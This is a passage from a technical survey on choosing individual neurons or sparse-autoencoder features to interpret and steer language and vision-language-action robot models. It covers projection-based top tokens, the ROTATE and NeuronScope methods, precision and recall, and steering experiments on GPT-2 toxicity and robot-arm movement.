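The researchers also tried a method that accounts for later layers. They amplified each feature while the model read 32 random pieces of text, then had GPT-4o mini describe the feature from the tokens whose scores changed most. These descriptions passed the input test for 74% of neurons, close to the projection's 71.2%. On the output test, they did somewhat better than the projection's descriptions for the Llama SAE features (53.1%) and slightly worse for the GPT-2 ones (36.5%). So the projection's main weakness is probably not that it ignores later layers, at least on average.

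Top tokens are therefore more useful for choosing neurons to change what a model writes than for choosing neurons to detect what it is reading. For example, a high rank for "slow" among a neuron's top tokens is weak evidence that the neuron fires on descriptions of slow movement. The text that activates the neuron is better evidence.

### Early layers and normalisation

The projection ignores how later layers process what a neuron adds, which matters most for neurons in early layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions from the projection did worse on the output test in early layers and gradually improved with depth.

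Avrahamy and colleagues measured vocabulary kurtosis, which is high when a few tokens stand out, in the weights of OLMo 2 7B. It was highest in the middle layers and the last few. The top tokens of a neuron in an early layer may therefore have no clear theme even if the neuron has a clear function.

One possible remedy is to compare neurons with the input embeddings instead of the output matrix, since early layers are closer to the input. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried this with SAE features from all layers and found no improvement. In Llama-3.1-8B, the descriptions passed the input test 12% of the time, against 14% with the output matrix. These figures are averages across layers, so the method could still help in the earliest ones.

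Another problem is that layer normalisation can change the order of a neuron's top tokens. Before GPT-2 applies its output matrix, it subtracts the average of the residual stream's entries from each entry, divides by their spread, multiplies each entry by a separate learned "gain", and adds a learned constant. Dividing every entry by the same number doesn't change the order of the tokens, but the gains can. In the toy model from earlier, the value vector (2, 1) has "up" as its top token and "left" in third place. If the gains are 0.5 and 2, the vector becomes (1, 2). "Left" then has the highest score, at 2, followed by "Up" at 1.3 and "up" at 1.2.

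This explains the average overlap of 64.5% that Geva and colleagues found, so normalisation changes about 11 of a GPT-2 neuron's top 30 tokens. They left normalisation out of their main analysis and report that their general findings hold either way. That is reassuring for a survey of many neurons, but a keyword count based on ten tokens could select a different neuron with normalisation than without it.

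Including the gains seems better, because the model applies them to everything in the residual stream. But the model adds the constant only once, to the total, so adding it to each value vector would push every neuron's list towards the same tokens. Llama and Gemma use a simpler normalisation that has gains but no constant.

### The sign of the activation

When a gated neuron's activation is negative, it promotes the tokens at the bottom of its list instead of those at the top.

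Avrahamy and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B whose function depends on the sign of its activation. Its activation reaches 2.76 on code with comparisons and minus signs, where it promotes words such as "negative" and "positive". Its activation is −4.53 on a sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817", where it promotes words such as "wasn't", "until" and "waiting". Someone who read only the tokens it promotes at positive activations would miss the second function, even though the negative activation is stronger in these examples.

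A neuron's weights can sometimes indicate that its top tokens don't show what it does. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sorts gated neurons into six classes according to whether their two input vectors and their value vector are parallel or at right angles. Neurons in one class, called "depletion" neurons, remove the direction that the gate vector detects.

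For example, suppose a neuron's gate and value vectors both point towards "dog", but its other input vector points the opposite way. When the residual stream contains the "dog" direction, its dot product with the gate vector is positive and its dot product with the other input vector is negative, so the activation is negative and the neuron subtracts "dog". Its top tokens might still be "dog" and "puppy", so anyone selecting neurons by reading those tokens, counting keywords or using semantic embeddings would mistake it for a neuron that promotes dogs. Comparing its three weight vectors would reveal the mistake without running the model.

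### Fragments and badly trained tokens

Glitch tokens can inflate a neuron's kurtosis, and they can also appear high on its list of top tokens even if the neuron is unrelated to them. Removing known glitch tokens before ranking partly fixes this and takes almost no effort.

A neuron's function is harder to identify when its top tokens are only fragments of what it helps write. A neuron that helps a model write "Golden Gate Bridge" may only need to promote "Golden", because other neurons can supply the rest. A reader would probably label it "gold". Some functions, such as responding to a token's position in the text, don't correspond to words, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that methods based on the vocabulary may not describe such functions well.

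### Splitting a neuron into several directions

Even a list without these problems can mix several meanings. To separate them into vocabulary channels, the ROTATE method of Avrahamy and colleagues takes a weight vector, w, and searches for another vector, v, that minimises

1 − cos(v, w) − λ × log(1 + K)

Here, cos(v, w) is the cosine similarity between v and w, and K is the kurtosis of v's vocabulary scores. The first part keeps v close to the original neuron. Without it, the search could return a vector that represents a clear concept but is only weakly related to the neuron. The last part rewards vectors whose scores are concentrated in a few tokens, and λ sets how strongly.

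ROTATE produces v by reflecting w in a mirror whose direction is set by a third vector, h:

v = w − 2 × (w·h) / (h·h) × h

For example, if w is (2, 1) and h is (1, −1), then v is (1, 2). A reflection never changes a vector's length, so the search only has to find the best direction. It adjusts h in small steps until the result stops improving.

Masking the most extreme tokens after each search is essential, because otherwise ROTATE keeps finding much the same direction. In a test with 20 rounds, the channels together accounted for 78% of the weight vector's length with masking and 19% without it. The channels are also fairly stable across different random starting points, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between matching channels.

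To test the channels, Avrahamy and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. They applied ROTATE to the gate vectors, which help determine what activates a neuron. They then had a language model describe each channel from its top tokens and best-matching texts.

A description counted as faithful if 40 sentences written to fit it activated the neuron significantly more than 40 neutral ones. Completeness measured whether the channels covered the different texts that activate a neuron. For each text, a judge had to pick the description of the best-matching channel from a list that also contained four descriptions from other neurons. For comparison, the researchers described the SAE features closest in direction to each neuron's gate vector.

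| Test and method | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Faithfulness, better SAE method | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Faithfulness, random | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 55% | 49% | 55% | 60% |
| Completeness, better SAE method | 44% | 41% | 42% | 49% |
| Completeness, random | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

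ROTATE clearly finds something real, but about half of the Gemma channels and 29% to 42% of the Llama channels fail the faithfulness test. Anyone using ROTATE to select neurons would still have to check each channel. ROTATE searches for channels without using text, but describing them requires text, so these results don't show what weights alone can reveal.

The channels' top tokens are also very different from the neuron's own. In a sample of 20 Gemma neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the neuron's top 200. Their median rank was 122,302 in a vocabulary of 256,000, close to the middle. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that ROTATE finds concepts that the ordinary projection doesn't show. It also means the neuron itself barely promotes many of these tokens, so a channel's list isn't convincing until someone has tested the channel against the neuron's behaviour.

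A simpler approach is to read further down the original list. Avrahamy and colleagues took the top 50 tokens as one channel, masked them, took the next 50, and so on. Only 10% of the descriptions were faithful and completeness was 4%, both lower than the random results, although they tested only 20 neurons. The method probably did poorly because it divides tokens by rank, not by meaning. If a neuron promotes words for both dogs and taxes, every block of 50 may contain some of each. The scores cover all the blocks, so they don't show that the first 50 tokens are useless.

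For value vectors, the researchers tested whether removing a channel removed its concept. They inserted the value vector into the model as if it were a word and had the model generate text from it. Removing a channel made its top tokens 87% to 90% less common in this text, while removing a different channel made them 14% to 24% more common on average. This suggests that the channels are separate, but the setting is artificial, so the test doesn't show how much each channel matters when the neuron fires on ordinary text.

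ROTATE's best results are for describing whole neurons. Avrahamy and colleagues combined the channel descriptions from both input vectors into one description for positive activations and one for negative ones. They then gave a language model a text that activated the neuron and had it pick the better explanation from two competing descriptions. They report that ROTATE's descriptions won two to three times as often as those from the other methods. Against descriptions optimised on activating text, ROTATE's largest margins were on moderately strong activations, where it won 63% to 69% of comparisons. On the strongest activations, it was nearly tied with descriptions that combined activating text and top tokens.

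This pattern makes sense, because descriptions based on the strongest activations should explain those activations best. But the comparison favours broad descriptions. The judge saw only texts that activated the neuron, so a description wasn't penalised for also listing concepts that don't activate it.

### Splitting a neuron by what activates it

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) look for a neuron's meanings in the text that activates it. GPT-4o reads the texts that activate the neuron most strongly and writes broad explanations, then splits these into narrower explanations with a single condition each, such as "activates on the symbol #". An algorithm clusters the narrower explanations by meaning. GPT-4o then rewrites one explanation from each cluster up to five times, keeping the versions that best predict the neuron's activations on other text.

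The method found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and two or three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting improved the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.464 to 0.516 in layer 20 of Llama. Liu and colleagues compared these scores only with those from the same method without rewriting, so the results show that rewriting helps, but not that splitting a neuron into several meanings predicts its activations better than a single description would.

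The number of meanings is also uncertain. The researchers studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may have more meanings than other neurons. In one published example, a neuron has six final explanations, all about computer code. They include symbols such as "#", the "#" that starts a comment in Python, and the start of a comment line. A person might well count these three as one meaning, so the method seems to have split it. The method also seems to have lost a meaning, because the original explanations mentioned words such as "calculate" and "compute" but none of the final six do.

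NeuronScope and ROTATE could complement each other. NeuronScope can find a trigger that doesn't correspond to particular tokens, but only if the trigger appears in its text. ROTATE doesn't depend on a choice of text, but it finds only directions that line up with the vocabulary. NeuronScope also describes only what activates a neuron, so it wouldn't reveal that the neuron for business competition promotes "war".

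### Are neurons the wrong thing to select?

If most neurons have several meanings, perhaps people should select SAE features instead. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for this in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Another Claude model described each one and predicted its activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for the features. The researchers also read the activating text for 50 features and 50 neurons, and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated things.

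They also checked whether the SAE's features duplicated existing neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer correlated above 0.3 with the feature. Paulo and colleagues likewise found much higher scores for SAE features than for neurons. Counting only the most active neurons on each token narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

This is good evidence that a random SAE feature is easier to interpret than a random neuron. However, people who select neurons don't pick them at random. They need a few good neurons for a concept, and a model can have those even if most of its neurons are hard to interpret. Both comparisons also rely mainly on what activates a neuron or feature, so they are weaker evidence about which has the clearer effect.

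Later work is more favourable to neurons. Ye and colleagues found similar interpretability scores for feed-forward neurons and SAE features. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that handle separate steps of a reasoning task. For example, when Llama has to name the capital of the state containing a given city, some neurons help it work out the state from the city. Steering these neurons changed the model's answer.

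In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Piotrowski (2026) found that some transcoder features are close copies of neurons. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from the block's input. In 13 published transcoders, Piotrowski looked for features whose input and output weights both closely matched those of a single neuron. In late layers, these features accounted for more than half of all feature activations. They also reappeared in newly trained transcoders, while the other features varied more between training runs.

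This is compatible with the 82% figure. Templeton and colleagues counted features in the residual stream, which also contains the results of attention. Piotrowski counted activations in imitations of feed-forward blocks, so a feature that is often active counts for more. Together, the results suggest that neurons are a reasonable unit for describing what feed-forward blocks do in late layers, but a poor one for describing everything else in the residual stream.

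Neurons have a practical advantage because they come with the model, while an SAE needs extra data and training. The trained SAE is also incomplete. In the largest one that Templeton and colleagues trained, 65% of the about 34 million features never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. If someone has already published a good SAE for a model, it makes sense to search its features as well as the neurons.

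Labels for SAE features need testing too. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose activating text suggested that it represented disclaimers, such as the model saying it is an AI. Without steering, the model gave disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strongly amplifying the feature eliminated them, though it should have made them more common if the label were right. At half that strength, the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher, but only some of these answers were fully coherent.

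## What does each method miss, what does it pick wrongly, and what does it cost?

Choosing neurons for a concept is a kind of search, so we can judge it by two standard measures for search engines, precision and recall:

precision = chosen neurons that fit the concept ÷ all chosen neurons

recall = chosen neurons that fit the concept ÷ all neurons in the model that fit it

For example, suppose OpenVLA has 50 neurons for "up", and a search returns ten neurons, eight of which are among the 50. The precision is 80%, but the recall is only 16%. That may be enough to steer a robot with a few neurons, but it would not be enough to remove the concept from the model.

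### Why recall is rarely known

Estimating precision only requires reading the chosen neurons' top tokens, but recall also depends on the neurons that nobody chose. If 50 of OpenVLA's 352,255 neurons fit, a person reading neurons at random would have to read about 7,000 on average to find one. At 8.5 minutes per neuron, the annotators' pace in the GPT-2 survey, that would take about 1,000 hours.

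It takes less work to read the neurons ranked just below the cutoff, such as those ranked 11th to 100th when a search keeps the top ten. This can show that the search kept too few neurons, but it won't reveal good neurons that the search ranked very low.

Another way to estimate recall is to compare two searches, much as ecologists estimate animal populations by catching animals twice. Suppose one search finds 40 good neurons, another finds 30, and 12 are in both. The first search found 12 of the second one's 30 neurons, or 40%. If the searches are independent, the first search probably found about 40% of all good neurons, which puts the total at about 100. But keyword searches and semantic embeddings both use top tokens, so they tend to find the same neurons and miss the same ones. This would make the overlap too large and the estimate of recall too high.

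The problem is easier when there is a complete set of labelled examples. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) describes a method that ranks labelled sentences by how strongly each activates a neuron. The neuron's score, called average precision, is high if sentences about the concept come first. If two of five sentences are about the concept and they rank first and third, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. The method can score every neuron, but people still have to decide how many of the top neurons to keep. The score is based only on what a neuron responds to, so it doesn't measure what the neuron promotes.

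Recall also depends on what counts as a fitting neuron. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) made four language models less toxic using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. They trained a classifier to find the direction in the residual stream that best separates toxic comments from others, then chose the 256 neurons in each model whose value vectors were closest to it. They also picked out the subset of these neurons with at least one top-ten token that GPT-4o labelled toxic.

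| Model | Neurons with a toxic top token | Share of DPO's effect from all 256 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (24 layers) | 59 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 2.5% |

If one toxic token among a neuron's top tokens is enough for it to count as fitting, the similarity search had a precision of 23% in GPT-2 and about 1% in Gemma. For the last column, Yang and colleagues set the 256 neurons' activations to their average values after DPO and measured how much of the drop in toxicity this reproduced. Most of the drop must have come from outside these neurons. In each model, 52% to 58% of all neurons had shifted at least slightly away from the toxic direction. If all of these count as fitting, any selection of a few hundred neurons has a recall close to zero.

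*NeuroActiSep* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with neurons that help detect factual errors in a model's answers. On the TriviaQA dataset, the selected neurons beat the average of random neurons from the same layers at every set size. In other tests, they had an advantage only in small sets, and a few hundred random neurons could recover much of the same information. When so many neurons carry some of the information, leaving one out is not clearly a mistake.

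### Opposites in the published lists

Häon and colleagues published the top tokens of 24 hand-picked neurons and ten that their automatic search found for "up". Some of the lists are mixed:

| Set | First tokens in the list | What else the neuron promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Low, hand-picked | low, high, low, high, High, LOW | The opposite |
| Low, hand-picked | low, medium, LOW, high, low, MEDIUM | The rest of the scale |
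| Low, hand-picked | low, lows, low, Darío, cushi, Valentín | Names and fragments |
| High, hand-picked | high, High, High, HIGH, HIGH, low | The opposite |
| Up, automatic | up, left, Up, up, Up | Another direction |
| Up, automatic | Up, up, Up, up, Down | The opposite |

Three of the 12 neurons for height promote both "low" and "high", while none of the 12 for speed promotes both "slow" and "fast". The keyword count allowed this because it rewarded "low" without penalising "high". Subtracting the number of opposite words would be an easy fix.

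The precision of the "up" group depends on how strict we are. It is 50% (five of the ten lists) if every token in a list must be a form of "up", 90% if more than half must be, and 100% if only the first must be.

A neuron that promotes both "low" and "high" may hardly favour one over the other. An activation of m multiplies the odds of "low" against "high" by

e^(m × (score of "low" − score of "high"))

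If the neuron's scores for two words are 2.1 and 2.0 and its activation is 0.5, it multiplies each word's weight by almost 3 before softmax rescales the probabilities, but it changes the odds between them by only about 5%. It makes words about height more likely but doesn't raise "low" much more than the other word.

Whether it is an error to group words with opposite meanings depends on the purpose. On the WikiLM sheet from the survey by Geva and colleagues, the annotator put "front", "rear", "forward" and "backwards" in the same pattern. That is reasonable for a survey of concepts, because all four words are about position or direction, but it would be a poor way to choose neurons that should move a robot forward.

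### Why automatic search confuses opposites

Training gives a token an output vector that matches the residual stream wherever that token is likely to come next. "Up" and "down" can both follow "she looked", "prices went" or "turn the volume", so their vectors must match many of the same states. The two vectors should have a lot in common, with a smaller part that distinguishes them.

For example, suppose the first number in a vector represents what "up" and "down" share, and the second represents upward as opposed to downward. Let "up" be (1, 0.5) and "down" be (1, −0.5). "Upward" appears in somewhat different sentences, so let it be (0.5, 1). The last column compares each neuron with the vector for "up" minus the vector for "down", which is (0, 1).

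| What the neuron promotes | Semantic embedding | Similarity to "up" | Similarity to "up" minus "down" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "up" | (1, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| "up" and "down" equally | (1, 0) | 0.89 | 0 |
| "upward" | (0.5, 1) | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| "down" | (1, −0.5) | 0.60 | −0.45 |

A search for "up" would rank the neuron that promotes both "up" and "down" above the one for "upward". Subtracting the vector for "down" corrects this by removing what "up" and "down" share.

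Subtraction wouldn't prevent a group from mixing "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", which Häon and colleagues warned about. Neurons for both could have "slow", "Slow" and "slowly" as their top tokens, so their semantic embeddings would be almost the same. The neurons might differ in what activates them or in which movements they promote, but the embedding includes neither.

The hand-picked neurons for "slow" have hints of such differences. One also promotes "calm" and "calmer", another promotes "tempo", and a third has four action tokens in its list. Someone reading the lists can notice this, but would still need to watch the robot to find out which neuron makes it careful.

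### What the time buys

Annotating every neuron in GPT-2 small at 8.5 minutes each would take

36,864 × 8.5 ÷ 60 ≈ 5,200 hours

or about two and a half years of full-time work. The same calculation for OpenVLA gives about 49,900 hours, or 25 years. Having a second person label every neuron, to check how often they agree, would double both figures. A simple yes or no for one concept would be faster, but even at 30 seconds per neuron, OpenVLA would take about 2,900 hours.

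Geva and colleagues' keyword search for safe language took less than five minutes. Annotating GPT-2 small would take longer than 60,000 such searches.

But Geva and colleagues' search found a few neurons for a concept they already had in mind. It didn't show how many other neurons for that concept they had missed, or what the rest of the model contains. A full annotation could reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, and would provide the total needed to calculate recall. Anyone could then use it to look up a new concept without reading the neurons again.

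Automated passes cover the whole model but leave most of the interpretation undone. Projecting all of OpenVLA's value vectors onto its 32,000 tokens takes about 46 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics card can do in seconds, as in Davies's lookup. This produces a score for every pair of neuron and token, but someone still has to decide which scores indicate a concept.

A language-model judge can do some of that work. If each question and answer takes about 300 tokens, judging every neuron in OpenVLA once would take about 106 million tokens. Asking about one concept at a time would multiply this by the number of concepts, so having the judge describe each neuron once and then searching the descriptions would use fewer tokens. The judge would get some descriptions wrong, though, and someone would have to read a sample to estimate how many.

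### Would a second attempt choose the same neurons?

Two annotators may disagree about the same list, and neither survey of top tokens measured how often this happens. One annotator's standard may also change after several hours of reading. A keyword count with fixed rules always gives the same answer for the same model, and so does an exact nearest-neighbour search, apart from ties.

The result can still depend heavily on settings such as the number of tokens counted. The first neuron in the table of published lists has six forms of "low" and three of "high" among its published tokens, which suggests it is a neuron for "low". A count of only its first five tokens ("low", "high", "low", "high" and "High") would find more forms of "high" and could put the neuron in the opposite set.

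An automated search repeats its errors each time it runs. When a neuron might stand for either "low" or height in general, two people may disagree about it, which at least signals a problem, but a program that counts only "low" will pick the neuron every time without warning.

Some automated methods also involve chance. K-means and the factorisation method of Shafran and colleagues start from random numbers, so two runs can produce different groups unless researchers fix the starting point. A language-model judge may change its answer when someone repeats or rewords the question, and its developer may withdraw that version of the model.

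Training an SAE adds another source of variation. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* measured this with a method that ranks SAE features by how their activity changes at key moments in a robot's movements. With a fixed SAE, changing the sample of robot runs made little difference, and in OpenVLA the top five features usually stayed the same. But when the researchers trained new SAEs from different random starting points, only zero to two of the top five features matched between any two SAEs.

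The different features could still have similar effects. In π0.5, switching off a top-ranked feature cut the robot's success rate by 67 to 89 percentage points on average, whichever of three SAEs it came from. So a selection can be useful even if it doesn't repeat exactly. Neurons don't vary in this way because they are part of the released model, so "neuron 263,305" means the same neuron to everyone using the same copy.

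### Does a selection survive fine-tuning?

People often adapt a model after someone has mapped its neurons. To see how fine-tuning affects neurons' top tokens, Häon and colleagues compared π0-FAST, a version of π0 that produces movements as tokens, with a copy fine-tuned on DROID, a large set of robot demonstrations. They counted how often each of the 200 most common tokens in DROID's written instructions appeared among neurons' top 100 tokens.

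These tokens were on average 1.2 times as common after fine-tuning. Almost all of the largest changes were in action tokens, and the model came to favour some of these over others. Häon and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes the model to produce the movements required for its new tasks and has only a modest effect on ordinary words.

This is encouraging, but the comparison used totals over all neurons. If "slow" moved from one neuron's list to another's, the total would stay the same, but anyone still using the first neuron for "slow" would have the wrong one. Davies compared neurons one by one, so the overlap he found between a base model and its instruction-tuned version is more relevant.

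Häon and colleagues also warn that a neuron's meaning can shift across models, tasks and time, so a neuron aligned with "up" in one setting may behave differently in another. They don't report how often this happens. Researchers can check whether the top tokens have changed after fine-tuning by projecting the chosen neurons' value vectors again, which takes less than a second.

That check can't detect changes in when a neuron fires. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined the 24-layer GPT-2 before and after DPO made it less toxic. The value vectors that promote toxic words kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, so their top tokens should be nearly the same. But these neurons fired less on prompts that used to produce toxic text, because small changes in many earlier weights had moved the residual stream away from the states that activate them.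 Scaling up the neurons' key vectors, so that more states activated them, brought the toxicity back.

Yang and colleagues also found a similarity of 0.99 in all four of their models, although activations shifted throughout the feed-forward layers. A list of "toxic neurons" made before DPO would therefore still accurately describe what those neurons promote, but it would be a poor guide to how much they contribute to the new model's behaviour.

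Up-to-date token lists don't guarantee useful neurons either. In the experiment with red and yellow packets of chips, the neurons the researchers chose for each colour failed to guide the robot reliably. They had taken the top tokens from the weights of the fine-tuned π0.5 itself, so outdated lists can't explain the failure.

### Comparing the methods

The methods also differ in how easily a person can explain why a neuron was chosen. With a keyword search, the reason might be that eight of the neuron's top ten tokens are forms of "low", which anyone can check. Nearest-neighbour grouping may include a neuron partly because of the other neurons in its group, which is harder to justify. A language-model judge can give a reason in plain words, but that reason may not be what determined its answer.

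In the table, "M" marks an entry based on a measurement or a count of published lists, and "I" marks an entry inferred from how the method works or calculated from assumptions.

| Method | Cost | Repeatability | Typical error | Ease of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual reading | 8.5 minutes per neuron (M) | Unknown, probably the lowest (I) | Finds patterns in random vectors, covering 16% of top tokens in GPT-2 (M) | High (I) |
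| Keyword search | Under 5 minutes for ten neurons (M) | Exact with fixed rules (I) | Includes opposites, in 3 of 12 height neurons (M) | High (I) |
| Clustering | About 1,400 hours to read 10,000 clusters (I) | Exact only with fixed settings and starting point (I) | Forms groups with no nameable concept (I) | Low (I) |
| kNN retrieval | Short computation, then about 4 hours to read 30 candidates (I) | Exact with fixed settings (I) | Includes mixed lists, in 5 of 10 "up" neurons (M) | Medium (I) |
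| Language-model judge | About 106 million tokens for OpenVLA (I) | Depends on wording and model version (I) | Reports patterns that people can't see, as with attention heads (M) | Medium (I) |

The error rates come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The repeatability of manual reading would be one of the easiest gaps to fill, because having two people each label the same 100 neurons would take about 28 hours of work in total.

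## Do the chosen neurons change a model's behaviour as intended?

A neuron can have convincing top tokens but little effect on a model's behaviour. The most direct test of a selection method is therefore to steer with the neurons it picks and measure whether the behaviour changes in the right direction. An experiment on GPT-2 comes closest to comparing manual and automated selection directly.

### Making GPT-2 less toxic

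Geva and colleagues gave GPT-2 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke very toxic text and had it continue each one for 20 tokens. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, an online service that rates text for toxicity, and counted those scoring above 0.5 as toxic. To steer the model, they set the activations of ten neurons to 3, which is fairly high for GPT-2.

They chose one set of ten neurons by hand, using the five-minute search for words such as "safe" and "peace". For the other set, they had Perspective rate each neuron's top 30 tokens as a piece of text, then drew ten at random from the neurons that scored below 0.1. They also tried two methods that don't involve choosing neurons. Self-debiasing finds the words that become more likely when extra text encourages the model to be toxic, then makes those words less likely. A word filter bans a fixed list of words.

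| Method | Toxic continuations | Threats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.5% | 16.4% | 21.7 |
| Ten hand-picked neurons | 30.8% | 6.0% | 25.3 |
| Ten neurons chosen by score | 52.7% | 13.3% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 7.8% | 23.9 |
| Word filter | 46.9% | 16.3% | Not reported |

The hand-picked neurons cut toxic continuations by 47%, compared with only 10% for the score-based ones. They also raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, by 17%, while the score-based neurons and self-debiasing raised it by about 10%. Activating the hand-picked neurons less strongly would probably have raised perplexity less but also removed less toxicity, so they might not beat self-debiasing at equal perplexity.

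The two sets of neurons were chosen by different criteria, so the results don't show that people choose neurons almost five times as well as algorithms do. The person looked for neurons that promote safe and polite words. The score only ruled out neurons that promote toxic words, so a neuron for kitchen equipment would have passed, and so would one with a meaningless list of words. Most neurons in GPT-2 probably score below 0.1, in which case the score-based set was close to a random sample.

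This makes the score-based set a reasonable baseline for the hand-picked one. Turning up ten arbitrary neurons does little, so the content of the hand-picked neurons must matter. But the experiment provides almost no evidence about automated selection. A nearest-neighbour search for "safe" and "thank" would have looked for the same thing as the person did, and might have found some of the same neurons.

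Even as a baseline, the score-based set isn't ideal. The hand-picked neurons are all in the second half of the model, while about half of a random draw from every layer would come from the first half, where top tokens are a poorer guide. Geva and colleagues also drew only one set, and a different ten neurons might have done better or worse.

### Speed and direction in simulation

Häon and colleagues used manual and automated selection for different concepts in one paper. They steered OpenVLA through ten simulated multi-step tasks from LIBERO-Long, such as putting objects in containers. For speed, they hand-picked sets of 10 and 20 neurons for "fast" and "slow" and held their activations at six values from 2 to 20. They ran each combination of neuron set and activation value ten times per task.

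On average, the robot's gripper moved 27.73% further with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones, and 148.54% further in the most extreme case. Comparing two sets of the same size and strength is a good design, because any general disruption should affect both. However, the 27.73% is not measured against the unsteered robot, so "fast" may have sped the robot up, "slow" may have slowed it down, or both.

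The effect also varied widely between comparisons. Häon and colleagues report effect sizes (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) from −0.091 to 1.419. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The negative value means that in at least one comparison the "slow" neurons produced slightly more movement than the "fast" ones.

All ten comparisons were statistically significant (p < 0.001), which is surprising for an effect of 0.091. If that figure is based on paired differences, reaching this level of significance would take about 1,300 pairs, but each setting had only 100 runs. The researchers may have counted every time step as a separate observation. That would overstate the certainty, because consecutive steps in a run are very similar.

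For "up", they used the automatic search and compared groups from different depths of the model. They averaged the results over three group sizes and the same number of strengths as before:

| Layers searched | Average Y-displacement |
|---|---|
| All | 0.098 |
| Second half | 0.086 |
| First half | 0.007 |

Neurons from the second half of the model had almost as much effect as those from the whole model. But the experiment had no "down" or random group for comparison, so some of the movement may have been a general response to strong steering. The paper also doesn't say whether Y is the vertical axis, and many robot simulators use Z for height.

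These results don't show which selection method is better, because the two were tested on different concepts and measured on different scales. A fair comparison would have needed an automatically selected set of neurons for "fast" or a hand-picked set for "up".

### Trials on a physical arm

The tests on a real robot had better controls, but they involved only hand-selected neurons. Häon and colleagues used π0-FAST to control a UR5, a common industrial arm. They first fine-tuned the model on 75 demonstrations of moving a toy penguin into a basket and 120 of moving a toy seal onto a plate. The penguin's path was low, medium or high, and the seal's movement was slow, medium or fast. The written instructions never mentioned height or speed, so fine-tuning did not directly link the word "low" to a low path.

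The researchers then held six neurons at an activation of 10. They compared this with no steering, with six random neurons at the same activation, and with extra words in the instruction, such as "low place penguin in basket". They ran each condition ten times.

The "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and the "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements. The "high", "fast" and random neurons made little difference. Adding words to the instruction had less effect than steering.

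Häon and colleagues suggest that "high" and "fast" failed because the model already treats its normal movements as high and fast. This is plausible, but the sets also differed in their top tokens. The "high" and "fast" neurons have cleaner top tokens, while several "low" and "slow" neurons promote opposites or unrelated fragments, so cleaner top tokens did not lead to larger effects here.

The sets also differ in depth. The model has 18 layers of 16,384 neurons. If the published index numbers follow layer order, all the "high" and "fast" neurons are in layers 15 to 17, while the "low" set includes one neuron from layer 1 and the "slow" set includes one each from layers 5 and 7. An early neuron's output passes through more layers, so these three could have had unusual effects. Steering them separately would show whether they did.

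The speed result is also limited because the "slow" neurons never controlled the arm in this test. At each step, the researchers calculated what every version of the model would do, but the arm carried out only the unsteered action. This gave all the versions the same camera images, which makes the comparison cleaner. But steering the arm would soon change those images, and its later movements might not stay slow.

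### Why random neurons may look too weak

Holding random neurons at the same activation as the chosen ones doesn't give them the same strength. Steering adds up the neurons' value vectors, each multiplied by the change in its activation. Suppose six value vectors have length 1, and steering raises each activation by 10. If they all point the same way, their sum has length 60. If they are at right angles to each other, as random vectors nearly are, it has length

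10 × √6 ≈ 24

The random set then pushes the residual stream less than half as far. The "low" neurons don't all point in exactly the same direction, so the true gap was probably smaller, but the random baseline probably still looked weaker than it should. With ten neurons, as in the GPT-2 experiment, the "low" set could push up to 3.2 times as far as the random set.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports an experiment with a better control. The researchers recorded a robot model's internal activity during one task and inserted it while the model was meant to do another. The physical arm performed the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. As a fair control, they also tried a random change of the same length, and the arm performed the recorded task in 0 of 25 and 1 of 23 runs. The experiment replaced all of the activity in two layers, so it doesn't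 show that changing selected neurons has the intended effect.

### Red and yellow packets

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* had much less encouraging results in its experiment with red and yellow packets of chips. The researchers steered π0.5 by holding the six neurons for a colour at 10, as in the UR5 trials. The instruction was always "Approach the chips", so any preference for a colour had to come from steering.

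They ran each condition ten times, with the packets' positions balanced, and scored each run by

closest distance to yellow − closest distance to red

For example, a robot that came within 5 cm of the red packets and 25 cm of the yellow ones would score 20. A successful "red" set should give positive scores and a successful "yellow" set negative ones.

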